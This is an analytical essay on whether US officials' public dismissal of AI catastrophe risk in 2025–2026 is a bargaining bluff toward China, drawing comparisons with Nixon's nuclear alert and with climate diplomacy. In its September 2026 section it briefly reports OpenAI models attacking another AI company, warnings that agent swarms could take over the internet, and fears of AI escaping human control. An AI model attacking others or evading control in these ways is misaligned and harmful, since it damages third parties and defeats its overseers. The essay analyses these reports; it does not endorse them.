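Nixon also did not fully control what the Soviets saw. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, found that officials fought some of his orders and ignored or only partly obeyed others, while commanders put extra effort into those that suited them. Many details of the alert therefore reflected the habits and interests of military organisations as much as any message from the president.

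Nixon might have failed even if he had been more frightening. Moscow supplied North Vietnam but did not command it, and may have been unable to deliver what he wanted. North Vietnam's leaders could also read about the American protests in the newspapers.

Sagan and Suri call the operation "the worst of all worlds" because it was both dangerous and ineffective. Much of the danger came from events Nixon had not planned. American intelligence officials worried that while real American forces were on the move, the Soviets might intercept a mock order from the nuclear exercise, perhaps one to use nuclear weapons. Laird agreed to confine the exercise to the Washington area. A government that feigns recklessness may therefore create dangers it can't control, and gain nothing if its rival doesn't connect the danger with a demand.

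### Climate denial as a bargaining position

Climate damage builds up over decades, and each country's emissions add a little to everyone's risk, so there is no single moment of crisis as in a game of chicken. Even so, one large government has repeatedly played down this shared danger, and other governments have had to decide how to respond.

The United States has abandoned two climate agreements. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries. He cited incomplete scientific knowledge, but also the cost to the American economy and the absence of limits on China and India. Three months later he acknowledged a finding by American scientists that human activity was largely responsible for recent warming, but still opposed the treaty. Donald Trump went further, calling climate change a hoax and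 writing in 2012 that the Chinese had invented the idea to hurt American manufacturing. But when he announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement of 2015, he talked mostly about jobs and money. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

When the United States left Kyoto, the countries that stayed gained bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only if its members included industrialised countries that had together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36%. After it left, any countries that had together produced more than about 9% could block the treaty by staying out. Russia, with 17%, could do so alone, and Japan could with one or two partners. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh later in 2001, the European Union let Russia, Japan and Canada count generous amounts of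 carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets. It had refused a deal on forests in November 2000, when the United States was among the countries asking for one.

After the United States left the Kyoto Protocol, the other countries formally kept their promises, but those promises required much less of them. Böhringer (2002), in *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn*, estimated that the American exit and the concessions made at Bonn left the protocol requiring almost no cuts beyond what would have happened anyway. The exit also removed the main buyer for Russia's spare emission permits, so the remaining countries could meet their targets cheaply. The United States avoided the cost of its own cuts, much like a state that races ahead on AI while others hold back, except that the other countries were not holding back very much.

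In 2017, Trump said he would renegotiate the Paris Agreement or replace it with a fairer deal. France, Germany and Italy replied the same day that it could not be renegotiated. The United States rejoined under Biden on the original terms.

American negotiators had already won an important concession in Paris in 2015, when other governments agreed that national emissions targets would not be legally binding, largely because binding targets would have needed the approval of a hostile US Senate. President Obama did not deny the danger of climate change, but he gained bargaining power from senators who cared less about it than he did. Foreign governments could check the senators' position by counting votes. This resembles strategic delegation, except that nobody had chosen the senators for that purpose. Of the episodes in this history, it is the best evidence that indifference can strengthen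 a country's bargaining position in climate talks.

Other states did not follow Trump out of the Paris Agreement during his first term, and several raised their promises. In 2020 China said it would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060, Japan and South Korea set the same goal for 2050, and the European Union raised its planned cut for 2030 from 40% to 55%. These promises are weak evidence that other states were making up for American inaction, because solar and wind power had become much cheaper and by late 2020 governments had reason to expect that the United States would soon be back. The Green Climate Fund, which gives money to poorer countries, is a better example. After Trump stopped American payments with $2 billion of a $3 billion pledge unpaid, Germany, Britain and France roughly doubled their contributions in 2019.

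Political scientists disagree about how much governments respond to each other on climate. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger (2020) reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews and concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do. Domestic fights between the winners and losers from those policies better explained their choices. If they are right, American denial should neither frighten other governments into doing more nor discourage them much.

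Håkon Sælen, Jon Hovi and colleagues (2020) are more pessimistic in *How US Withdrawal Might Influence Cooperation under the Paris Climate Agreement*. They simulated countries that make pledges and adjust them in response to one another. The effect of an American withdrawal depended heavily on how far countries matched each other's efforts. Over time, the withdrawal did more harm through other countries' emissions than through America's own. This result comes from a model, but it describes what would happen if climate politics were closer to a trust game than to Chicken.

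### What differs in AI

Trump has compared fears about AI with fears about climate change, but the two dangers are quite different for a foreign government interpreting such a remark. By 2017, other governments had decades of temperature records and their own climate scientists, who broadly agreed with each other. They could learn something about American policy from an American president's doubts, but very little about the climate.

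When Mao said that the world could live through a nuclear war, his listeners already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Khrushchev's own scientists had tested hydrogen bombs. The statement may have changed Khrushchev's opinion of Mao, but it gave him no reason to change his view of how destructive nuclear weapons were.

AI experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and they have no agreed record of past AI disasters to settle the matter. Foreign officials therefore can't easily tell whether an American president who calls the danger a hoax is reckless, misinformed or right.

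No government has yet had to handle an AI catastrophe, and this lack of a record also makes conduct harder to interpret. Soviet officers knew what a bomber on alert was for, even if they could not guess why Nixon had sent it up. An AI company that skips a safety test with its government's approval might be indifferent to disaster, but it might also be saving money or have good reason to think the test unnecessary. Robert Johnson could compare Mao's words with more than a decade of Chinese military behaviour and conclude that China was cautious. A Chinese analyst trying to do the same for Washington would have to judge it by its behaviour in other kinds of crisis.

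## What American officials have said since the Paris summit

When American officials were asked about or discussed AI risk in 2025, they mostly talked about something else or objected to international rules, without denying the risk. President Trump's flat denials came in September 2026, after researchers at AI companies publicly warned that the technology might wipe out humanity.

The table sorts the main statements by the four kinds of dismissal: calling a catastrophe improbable, ranking it below losing to a rival, rejecting international rules, and changing the subject. Several statements fit more than one kind.

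| Date | Speaker and setting | Kind of dismissal | Request to China about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vance, AI summit in Paris | Changes the subject, and ranks danger below the cost of holding back | None |
| July 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | Puts winning first, but accepts some risks | None |
| 23 September 2025 | Trump, UN General Assembly | None, since he says AI could be dangerous | None |
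| 24 September 2025 | Michael Kratsios, UN Security Council | Rejects international rules and belittles existential risk | To spread AI through deals, as he asked all members |
| 20 February 2026 | Kratsios, AI summit in New Delhi | Rejects international rules | None |
| 10 September 2026 | Trump, to reporters in Dallas | Denies any concern about extinction, and ranks defeat as the real worry | None |
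| 14 September 2026 | Trump, social media posts and a call to a conference | Denies the danger | None |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump, post before meeting Xi | Opposes curbs | None |

### The Paris speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes at a plenary session in the Grand Palais on 11 February 2025. His main subject was regulation, and the news report by Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, ran under a headline about red tape. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", stay free of ideological bias and create jobs for American workers, and that the administration would resist excessive regulation.

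In Roll Call's transcript of almost 2,400 words, Vance never mentions extinction or loss of control. He uses the word "safety" five times. He says he hasn't come to talk about safety, and he uses the word twice in warning about big companies that ask for safety regulations. He predicts that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. Near the end, he allows that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window", but adds that "focus matters".

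Vance didn't deny catastrophic risks either. He was blunt in rejecting the fear that AI would replace workers, telling the audience that it would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. He made no comparable prediction about catastrophe.

Vance's "hand-wringing" line comes in the middle of a passage about electricity. He had just complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, and he went on to say that power plants and chip factories would decide who won. He was arguing that worry gets in the way of building. Someone could believe that and still think the worry is reasonable, though Vance gave no sign that he did.

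He closed with a story about a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. His hosts had let him hold it the day before. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He then spoke of "other things that could be conceived of as dangerous, things like AI", and warned that holding back would damage the whole project that Lafayette and the American founders began.

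This is closest to the second kind of dismissal, in which the speaker accepts a danger but ranks something else above it. Vance, though, weighed the danger mainly against lost prosperity and liberty, and only partly against defeat by a rival. The sword is also a poor comparison for the catastrophe that most worries AI researchers, in which an AI system escapes control, because a sword is always in somebody's hands.

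Vance did see one large danger in AI: its use by America's enemies. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to stop adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He didn't name China, but his examples of subsidised technology from such regimes were security cameras and 5G equipment, which China exports in large quantities. He warned that a country that bought them would be "chaining" itself to an authoritarian master.

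Hodges, writing in The Daily Signal (2025), counted the Chinese Communist Party among the audiences for Vance's speech. But Vance addressed his advice about China to the country's potential customers. His only message to Beijing was a promise to block theft and misuse, and he didn't propose that it slow down or accept any limit.

He was much more specific with Europe. He said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He objected to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and to the cost of complying with the EU's privacy law. Neither law has much to do with AI catastrophes. He also asked European governments to be optimistic about AI.

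At the time of the summit, the administration had not yet rejected international rules in general. Vance said that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI instead of strangling it. His refusal to sign the summit's final statement therefore showed that he disliked that text, and other governments could infer little from it about how much danger he saw.

### Risk in the AI Action Plan

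Vance mentioned in Paris that the administration was writing a plan for AI, and the White House published it in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan sounds uninterested in mutual restraint. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

Yet parts of the plan deal with the dangers Vance passed over. In a section on testing the most advanced models, the White House accepts that they "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI listed this section among those that most pleased the institute.

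The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, was to do the testing with agencies that specialise in cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the tests would assess how people might misuse powerful models, for example to design new biological or chemical weapons, and how the models might behave unpredictably. A summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* also lists biosecurity measures and research on interpretability, the study of how an AI system arrives at its answers.

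The plan's drafters were clearly more worried about misuse than about loss of control. In these accounts of the plan, the concern closest to loss of control is unpredictable behaviour. But a foreign official who read beyond the first page would have had trouble believing that Washington saw no danger. Racing while testing also resembles the quiet precautions one would expect from a government that worries about AI but worries more about losing the race.

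### Two speeches at the United Nations

Two months later, on 23 September 2025, Trump himself told the UN General Assembly that AI "could be one of the great things ever" but could also be dangerous (The Signal, *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals*, 2025). In the same speech, he called on world leaders to stop developing biological and nuclear weapons, and said that an AI system under development could help verify that they had stopped.

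Of the American statements, this one came closest to proposing restraint on all sides with a means of checking it. But the restraint would apply to weapons, and AI would be used to check compliance.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a harder line at the Security Council the next day. Before he spoke, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, had told the council that humans might irreversibly lose control of AI, and that governments should plan for this even if it was unlikely. Bengio also said that countries that don't trust each other would need ways to verify any agreement. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke immediately before Kratsios and called for AI to stay under human control.

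Kratsios did not reply directly to any of this. In the transcript published as the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He then lists social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endanger progress.

Kratsios's use of "so-called" suggests that he doubted whether existential risk was real. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also traces the American position on global rules partly to scepticism about large-scale risks. Still, Kratsios attacked the preoccupation with existential risk without saying that the risk was zero.

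He also accepted that AI could do serious harm. He said improper use could erode deterrence, destabilise relations between states and strengthen political control over citizens. He thought too much regulation would add to the danger by concentrating AI in a few hands, making it more likely that somebody would use it for "tyranny and conquest".

With China's representative in the room, Kratsios had an obvious chance to say what the United States would want in return for restraint. He instead described an export programme for American AI and called on every member of the council to build prosperity and security through similar deals. Axios (2025) concluded from his speech that if AI disasters happen, the United States may stay out of any global agreement on how to deal with them.

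### A shorter sentence in New Delhi

Kratsios led the American delegation to the next major AI summit, in New Delhi, and spoke on its last day, 20 February 2026. The other delegations were about to issue a leaders' statement on how to handle the technology. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told them, adding that the administration had said this many times (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

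In New Delhi, Kratsios went further than Vance had in Paris and rejected global governance of AI without qualification. In Paris the United States had wanted friendlier international rules, and at the Security Council Kratsios had objected to centralised control by international bodies. He gave the same reason as before, that bureaucracy would slow down the use of AI.

The objection covered domestic rules as well as treaties. Common Dreams discussed his speech alongside congressional Republicans' attempts to stop states from regulating AI, including a ten-year ban on state regulation that the Senate removed from a large budget bill in 2025. A government that opposes AI rules both at home and abroad probably didn't adopt that position just to bargain with China, though it could still use the position in bargaining.

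*The United States does not want to hear about global governance* (2026), a translated news story on the Czarnik for Senate campaign website, reports that Kratsios also urged the summit to drop its ideological preoccupation with risk. That would match what he told the Security Council, but the source is too weak to confirm his wording.

### Two weeks in September 2026

The argument intensified sharply in the second week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that both companies were gambling with people's lives. He said the staff building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

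On Thursday 10 September, as Trump left Dallas after a Republican Party convention for the midterm elections, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He said he was concerned that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win, and put the American lead over China at about a year.

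Trump's answer combines the first two kinds of dismissal, because he denied the danger and then said which danger he feared instead. He treated the lead as something the country would lose by slowing down. But the lead could also support the opposite conclusion, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the developer in front is the one that can make everybody safer by slowing down.

Over the following weekend, the researchers' employers issued warnings too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development. OpenAI models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, and said companies would need the government's help with "international coordination".

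Trump's language hardened at the same time. On Sunday 13 September, he was still complaining that "very negative forces" were exaggerating concerns over AI, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and called himself the "Hoax Buster". *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself* (Walker, 2026) reported that he described people who warned of AI's harms as "treasonous" and "traitors".

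Read literally, "all other things bad" includes the biological weapons and cyberattacks that his own Action Plan had directed agencies to test for fourteen months earlier. His other posts that day also fit poorly with the word "hoax", because they suggest he thinks AI companies might need restraining. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, as ABC News reported. He also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, in a post quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026).

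Trump was mostly talking to Americans. Basu notes that Trump listed fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking it. His AI adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

That Monday Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker for an audience of thousands of technology executives, investors and company founders, including people with a financial interest in data centres. *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* (Kobie, 2026) quotes the president assuring them that "the robots will not be taking over" and that data centres "make people wealthy".

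In the posts, Trump mentioned China only to say that it was the one party happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He seems to have assumed that Beijing wanted America to slow down and would gain if it did.

Ten days later, Xi Jinping came to the White House on a state visit. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as continued opposition to guardrails. That reading is much more consistent with everything else he had said that month than a freeze on development, which the phrase alone could almost describe. Trump was milder when he stood beside Xi, who spoke of keeping AI under human control. He said that they would discuss security, technology and AI, and that they could achieve a great deal by focusing on their common interests. He did not repeat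 the word "hoax" in the remarks the newspaper quoted.

### From playing down safety to denying the danger

Trump's statements give the clearest comparison because the speaker is the same. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that AI could be dangerous. Less than a year later he called the danger a hoax. The second remark contradicts the first, though neither was a considered statement of policy and the first was only an aside in a very long speech.

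The change was less sudden for the administration as a whole. Kratsios had already belittled existential risk at the Security Council, and Vance may have privately agreed with him. Officials can avoid a subject in a prepared speech, but the reporters in Dallas asked Trump directly about extinction. Some of the difference between 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from being asked rather than from a new opinion. Being asked can't explain the posts of 14 September, which Trump wrote unprompted and which went well beyond what he had told the reporters.

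Officials' explanation for the warnings also changed. In Paris, Vance suspected that big AI companies wanted safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. In September 2026 Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Although the two men disagreed about whether regulation would help or ruin the companies, both refused to believe that the companies might be frightened of AI.

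The later statements are weaker moves in a game of Chicken than the earlier ones. The tactic works best for a government that admits the danger and races anyway, and no American official in this record took that position. Vance came closest when he described AI as a dangerous sword that free nations had to pick up. Trump's warning in Dallas about failing to win would also have fit if he hadn't first denied any concern about extinction.

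None of these officials told China what it could do to obtain American restraint. They made no threat, and they did not offer the assurance that Schelling says must accompany one. They asked Europe to leave American companies alone and other countries not to buy Chinese technology. They may have been more specific with Beijing in private. The public proposal to coordinate with other countries came from Altman. In his posts the following Monday, Trump attacked the calls for restraint and did not take up Altman's proposal.

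## Strategy or belief: testing the explanations

If American officials were bluffing, they may have stated the concessions they wanted only in private, so outsiders need evidence that would be hard for a bluffer to fake.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, Robert Jervis (1970) divided such evidence into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a speech, gets its meaning from a shared understanding, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe comes from a government's real intentions or abilities and would therefore be hard to fake. A private conversation is an index if the officials don't know that anyone is listening. If they suspect a microphone, they can stage the conversation, which makes it a signal.

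Trump's posts about a hoax are signals. The rules he cancels, the people he appoints and the technology he lets China buy are closer to indices, because they have consequences whatever anyone thinks of them. Leaks fall in between, since an aide who describes a White House quarrel to a reporter is usually trying to win it.

*Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo 2014) covers how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs, vivid events and personal impressions of the other leader, while intelligence agencies relied on counting weapons, which they knew how to do. Anyone judging Trump's views on AI can easily give vivid evidence too much weight, as those leaders did, because "HOAX" in capital letters is much more memorable than an unpublished plan for testing AI models.

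### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what we should expect to find if each of the four explanations is right.

| Evidence | Bargaining feint | Sincere disbelief | Greater fear of losing | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Alarm about catastrophe | Same as in public | Alarm about catastrophe, and more about China | Talk of votes, donors and markets |
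| Audience | Rivals | Anyone | Rivals and the public | Voters, investors and donors |
| Demand | Rivals must hold back | None on rivals | Limits on both sides, with checks | Critics at home must back off |
| Consistency over time | Steady public denial | Steady until an accident or briefing | Varies with the state of the race | Varies with elections and markets |
| Precautions at home | Real but hidden | Few | Real, unless they slow the race | Cheap and well publicised |

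A bluffer has to hide his precautions, because they would reveal his fear as clearly as an admission would.

Private alarm does not by itself prove that an official who publicly dismisses catastrophic risk is bluffing, because the official may fear losing to a rival even more than catastrophe. What the official demands of the rival is better evidence, since a bluffer wants the rival to stop while continuing himself.

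### No known admission of a bluff

As of early December 2026, no known memoir, leaked document or named official had described the dismissive talk as a negotiating tactic. Insiders had chances to do so in the week of the "hoax" posts of 14 September, when The Atlantic, The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times all published accounts of the administration's quarrel over AI.

The insiders in the Times account gave a different motive for Trump's combative stance. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) summarizes them as saying that it was really about the markets, because he feared that a pause in AI-driven growth could crash the whole economy. If so, the fear he was hiding would be of an economic crash rather than an AI catastrophe.

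The absence of a leak is stronger evidence against a feint if a real feint would probably have leaked. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the talk is a feint, and an even chance that a feint would have leaked by now, should lower the 20% estimate to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. Trump's instruction in 2017 to tell the South Koreans that he was crazy reached the press within weeks, which suggests that his aides don't keep such things secret for long. But Nixon's alert stayed secret from the public until the 1980s, and a plan known to two or three people could still be secret today.

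The leaks do reveal private worry. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met almost daily for months with officials worried about the lack of safeguards, according to the Journal's account, relayed in The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. The meetings began after David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, phoned Trump in May 2026 and got him to scrap an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new models. Wiles and Bessent later persuaded Trump to sign a more limited version. Over the summer, after a series of unexpected AI failures, some officials who had championed unregulated growth quietly admitted that scenarios they used to laugh off no longer seemed far-fetched, Raw Story reports. The scenarios included AI-enabled cyberattacks, dangerous uses of biology and interference with military systems.

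Wiles and Bessent worried about the risk in private, while Trump denied it in public, and they were trying to change his mind. If his denial had been a bargaining tactic, he would have secretly shared their fears. But then they would hardly have needed months of meetings, and he would have had little reason to drop the May order, since he could have kept it while still calling the danger exaggerated.

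### What Washington wanted from other countries

In September 2026 the United States hosted a meeting of technology ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China. A White House official said beforehand that the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reports that American officials held up their own light regulation as a model. This was nearly the opposite of asking for restraint. A government that hoped to frighten others into caution should have welcomed their regulation.

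A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Curi that American officials had wanted to avoid the subject of data centres at the meeting, partly because Chinese representatives were in the audience and partly because the subject had become contentious in the midterm elections. Officials this careful about their message could also have bluffed about AI risk, but the subject they wanted to keep from the Chinese was a domestic argument over data centres.

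The administration also had a deliberate bargaining strategy for AI, though the strategy drew on a different source of power. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) describes Trump's belief that other countries need AI and must choose between American and Chinese systems. He wanted to use the American lead to win customers and investment. A government trying to sell AI has a reason to call it safe.

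Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, used language closer to the bargaining argument in a May opinion piece for Townhall (2026). He wrote that the United States now had the leverage for an AI deal with China that it had lacked two years earlier. But he based the deal on "mutual threat" and wanted the two presidents to acknowledge the shared risk in a joint statement. His approach would require Washington to stop dismissing the danger.

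Trump has also been openly cautious about provoking China. In November 2026, hours after the White House ordered a crackdown on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, he told reporters that acting could cause "a blow-up with China" and that he understood both sides. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) presents the remark as a sign of deep divisions over China policy. A trade dispute is a much smaller danger than an AI catastrophe, but a leader who wanted a reputation for recklessness would have to build it in disputes like this one. Trump instead showed that he wanted to avoid a confrontation.

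### Vance and the pause

JD Vance gave the clearest statement of the third explanation, the greater fear of losing. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause, and that Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He also said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition with China pushes an American company to keep building a dangerous system.

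Vance treated the pause as a serious question whose answer depended on China, when he could have told Douthat that AI would not get out of control. This is nearly the reverse of feigned recklessness, because he implied that America might be able to hold back if China did too. The remark would help a Chinese official trying to decide whether the race was a trust game, although it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which America would race even if China paused.

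He was speaking to an American journalist three months after the Paris speech and gave no sign of having a proposal for China, so the interview is better evidence of his reasoning than of any policy.

Vance's other stated worries about AI are harder to interpret, because someone could share them all and still think that a runaway AI system was science fiction. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported in September that he was disturbed by a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and by people who used AI for advice about their marriages. Earlier that year, he had told Air Force Academy graduates that humans must make decisions over life and death.

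### Who promoted the race argument

Technology companies had been using the argument about China for years before Vance made it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking a Californian bill on safety testing on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman had already told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

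The industry also has close ties to the administration. Michael Kratsios used to be a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks kept financial ties to a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI. In 2026 Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang were telling Trump directly that losing ground to China mattered more than safeguards at home, according to Raw Story.

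None of this shows that the officials are insincere. Companies may seek out politicians who already agree with them, and an investor may put money into AI because he thinks it is safe. Transformer also has an interest in the debate, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Sacks would presumably count the foundation among those funding alarm about AI.

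The lobbying helps to show whether backers chose these officials as a form of strategic delegation. Technology companies and their executives gave $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund, and a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million for candidates who favour AI. According to Transformer, the companies wanted government contracts, lighter regulation and returns on their investments. If they helped to put people who dismiss AI risk in charge, they seem to have done it to influence American law rather than to frighten China, though China would face the same leaders either way.

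### The case for sincere disbelief

People who deny that AI is dangerous may believe what they say, though those who fear AI tend to assume they are bluffing or have been paid. A reasonable person could look at the AI companies' behaviour and conclude that their warnings are not serious. In September 2026 Reuters reported on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public. The company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A sceptic might say that people who truly expected that would stop building it.

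Sacks argues that the alarm is manufactured. Basu reports that when the warnings spread in September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested they were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing threat that open-source AI poses to the leading companies. His wider argument about a well-funded campaign is partly true. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded two research centres that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

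Funding can explain why a warning spreads, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. Sacks's theory also does not easily explain Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before issuing his warning, or researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who warn of loss of control without running an AI company. The companies may also keep building because they expect a less careful rival to build the same thing if they stop. Despite these problems with his argument, Sacks's disbelief is sincere if he finds the argument convincing.

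The sceptics also have a coherent view of the technology. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks, "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". On this view, winning the AI race means that the world uses American chips and software, much as it might use American aircraft. There is no finish line after which one country dominates the other. AI has advanced very quickly since Krishnan said this, but the belief guided policy while he and Sacks were the main architects of the administration's AI agenda.

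Sacks's position on chips supports this reading. He has argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, because a ban would encourage China to make its own. An official who secretly feared a runaway Chinese AI, or who wanted China to slow down, would not want to sell it the hardware. Chip sales are much closer to an index than speeches are, because China can use the chips. The sales also bring in money, so they don't prove that the dismissal of risk is sincere, but they would be very hard to explain if it were a bluff.

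The government's disorganisation also fits the view that the dismissal is sincere. In mid-September 2026 no single official was coordinating AI policy, and the White House post for cyber and emerging technology that existed under Biden was gone. Raw Story adds that several officials working on AI security had recently left. A president who was privately terrified of AI would surely have filled those posts. Ordinary neglect would look much the same, but neglect usually means that the person in charge thinks other things matter more.

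Trump has called many things hoaxes, from climate change to the affordability crisis, so he could have said the same about AI without any bargaining strategy in mind. Basu thinks AI suits Trump's instincts almost perfectly. It offers him a race that America is winning, huge construction projects, a booming stock market and technology leaders competing for his attention, and the people who want to slow it down are experts telling him no. Basu reports that Trump has come to see the boom as his own, and the demand for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Those are also reasons for him to want the danger to be false, which would make it easier for him to believe that it is.

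The explanation that Trump is sincere has to account for the times he admitted some danger, as at the United Nations in 2025. On 21 September 2026 he again called the fears a hoax, but Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes him promising in the same post that "we will be careful". He said the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would rein things in if necessary. This makes sense if he sees AI as something that criminals and badly behaved companies might misuse and the police can deal with. In June he told Axios (2026) that a week earlier he might have considered Anthropic a threat to national security. He evidently thinks an AI company can be dangerous, which is different from thinking that AI could escape everyone's control.

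### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, fifteen days after the first "hoax" posts, Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House to announce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The administration had made "super intelligence" its official name for AI that day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The pact mentions possible future laws but creates none, and Trump called it "morally binding".

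A president who thinks the danger is a hoax seems to have no reason to arrange this. He might have hidden his concern all along, changed his mind, given in to pressure, or seen an easy way to look responsible.

If the government was hiding its concern, it had little reason to publicize its precautions. A government that wanted China to think it was unafraid would have kept them quiet, but Trump announced these with the country's best-known executives around the table. Some earlier precautions fit that explanation better. By August the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some advanced models before their release, but it did not publish it. The Commerce Department had also been running voluntary reviews, which by early October had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). But the companies taking part knew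 about the reviews and reporters soon found out, so the reviews were poorly hidden. The administration was also still arguing over its approach to regulation, which is a more ordinary reason for not publishing the framework.

Published precautions could also have helped a bluff by assuring China that the United States would still be careful if it raced alone. But nobody in the administration presented the Accord that way, and a page of voluntary promises would do little to reassure anyone.

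Trump also did not sound as if he had changed his mind. On the day of the signing, he promised not to "stifle" AI. When a reporter asked whether government guardrails were necessary, he called for "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). He had said much the same about law enforcement eight days earlier.

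Pressure explains the timing better. There had been a run of alarming safety failures that summer, the companies' own leaders were asking for limits, and Wiles and Bessent were pushing for oversight inside the administration. Scott Kupor, co-chair of Trump's AI policy task force, told Curi that the administration had to show Americans it took their anxieties seriously.

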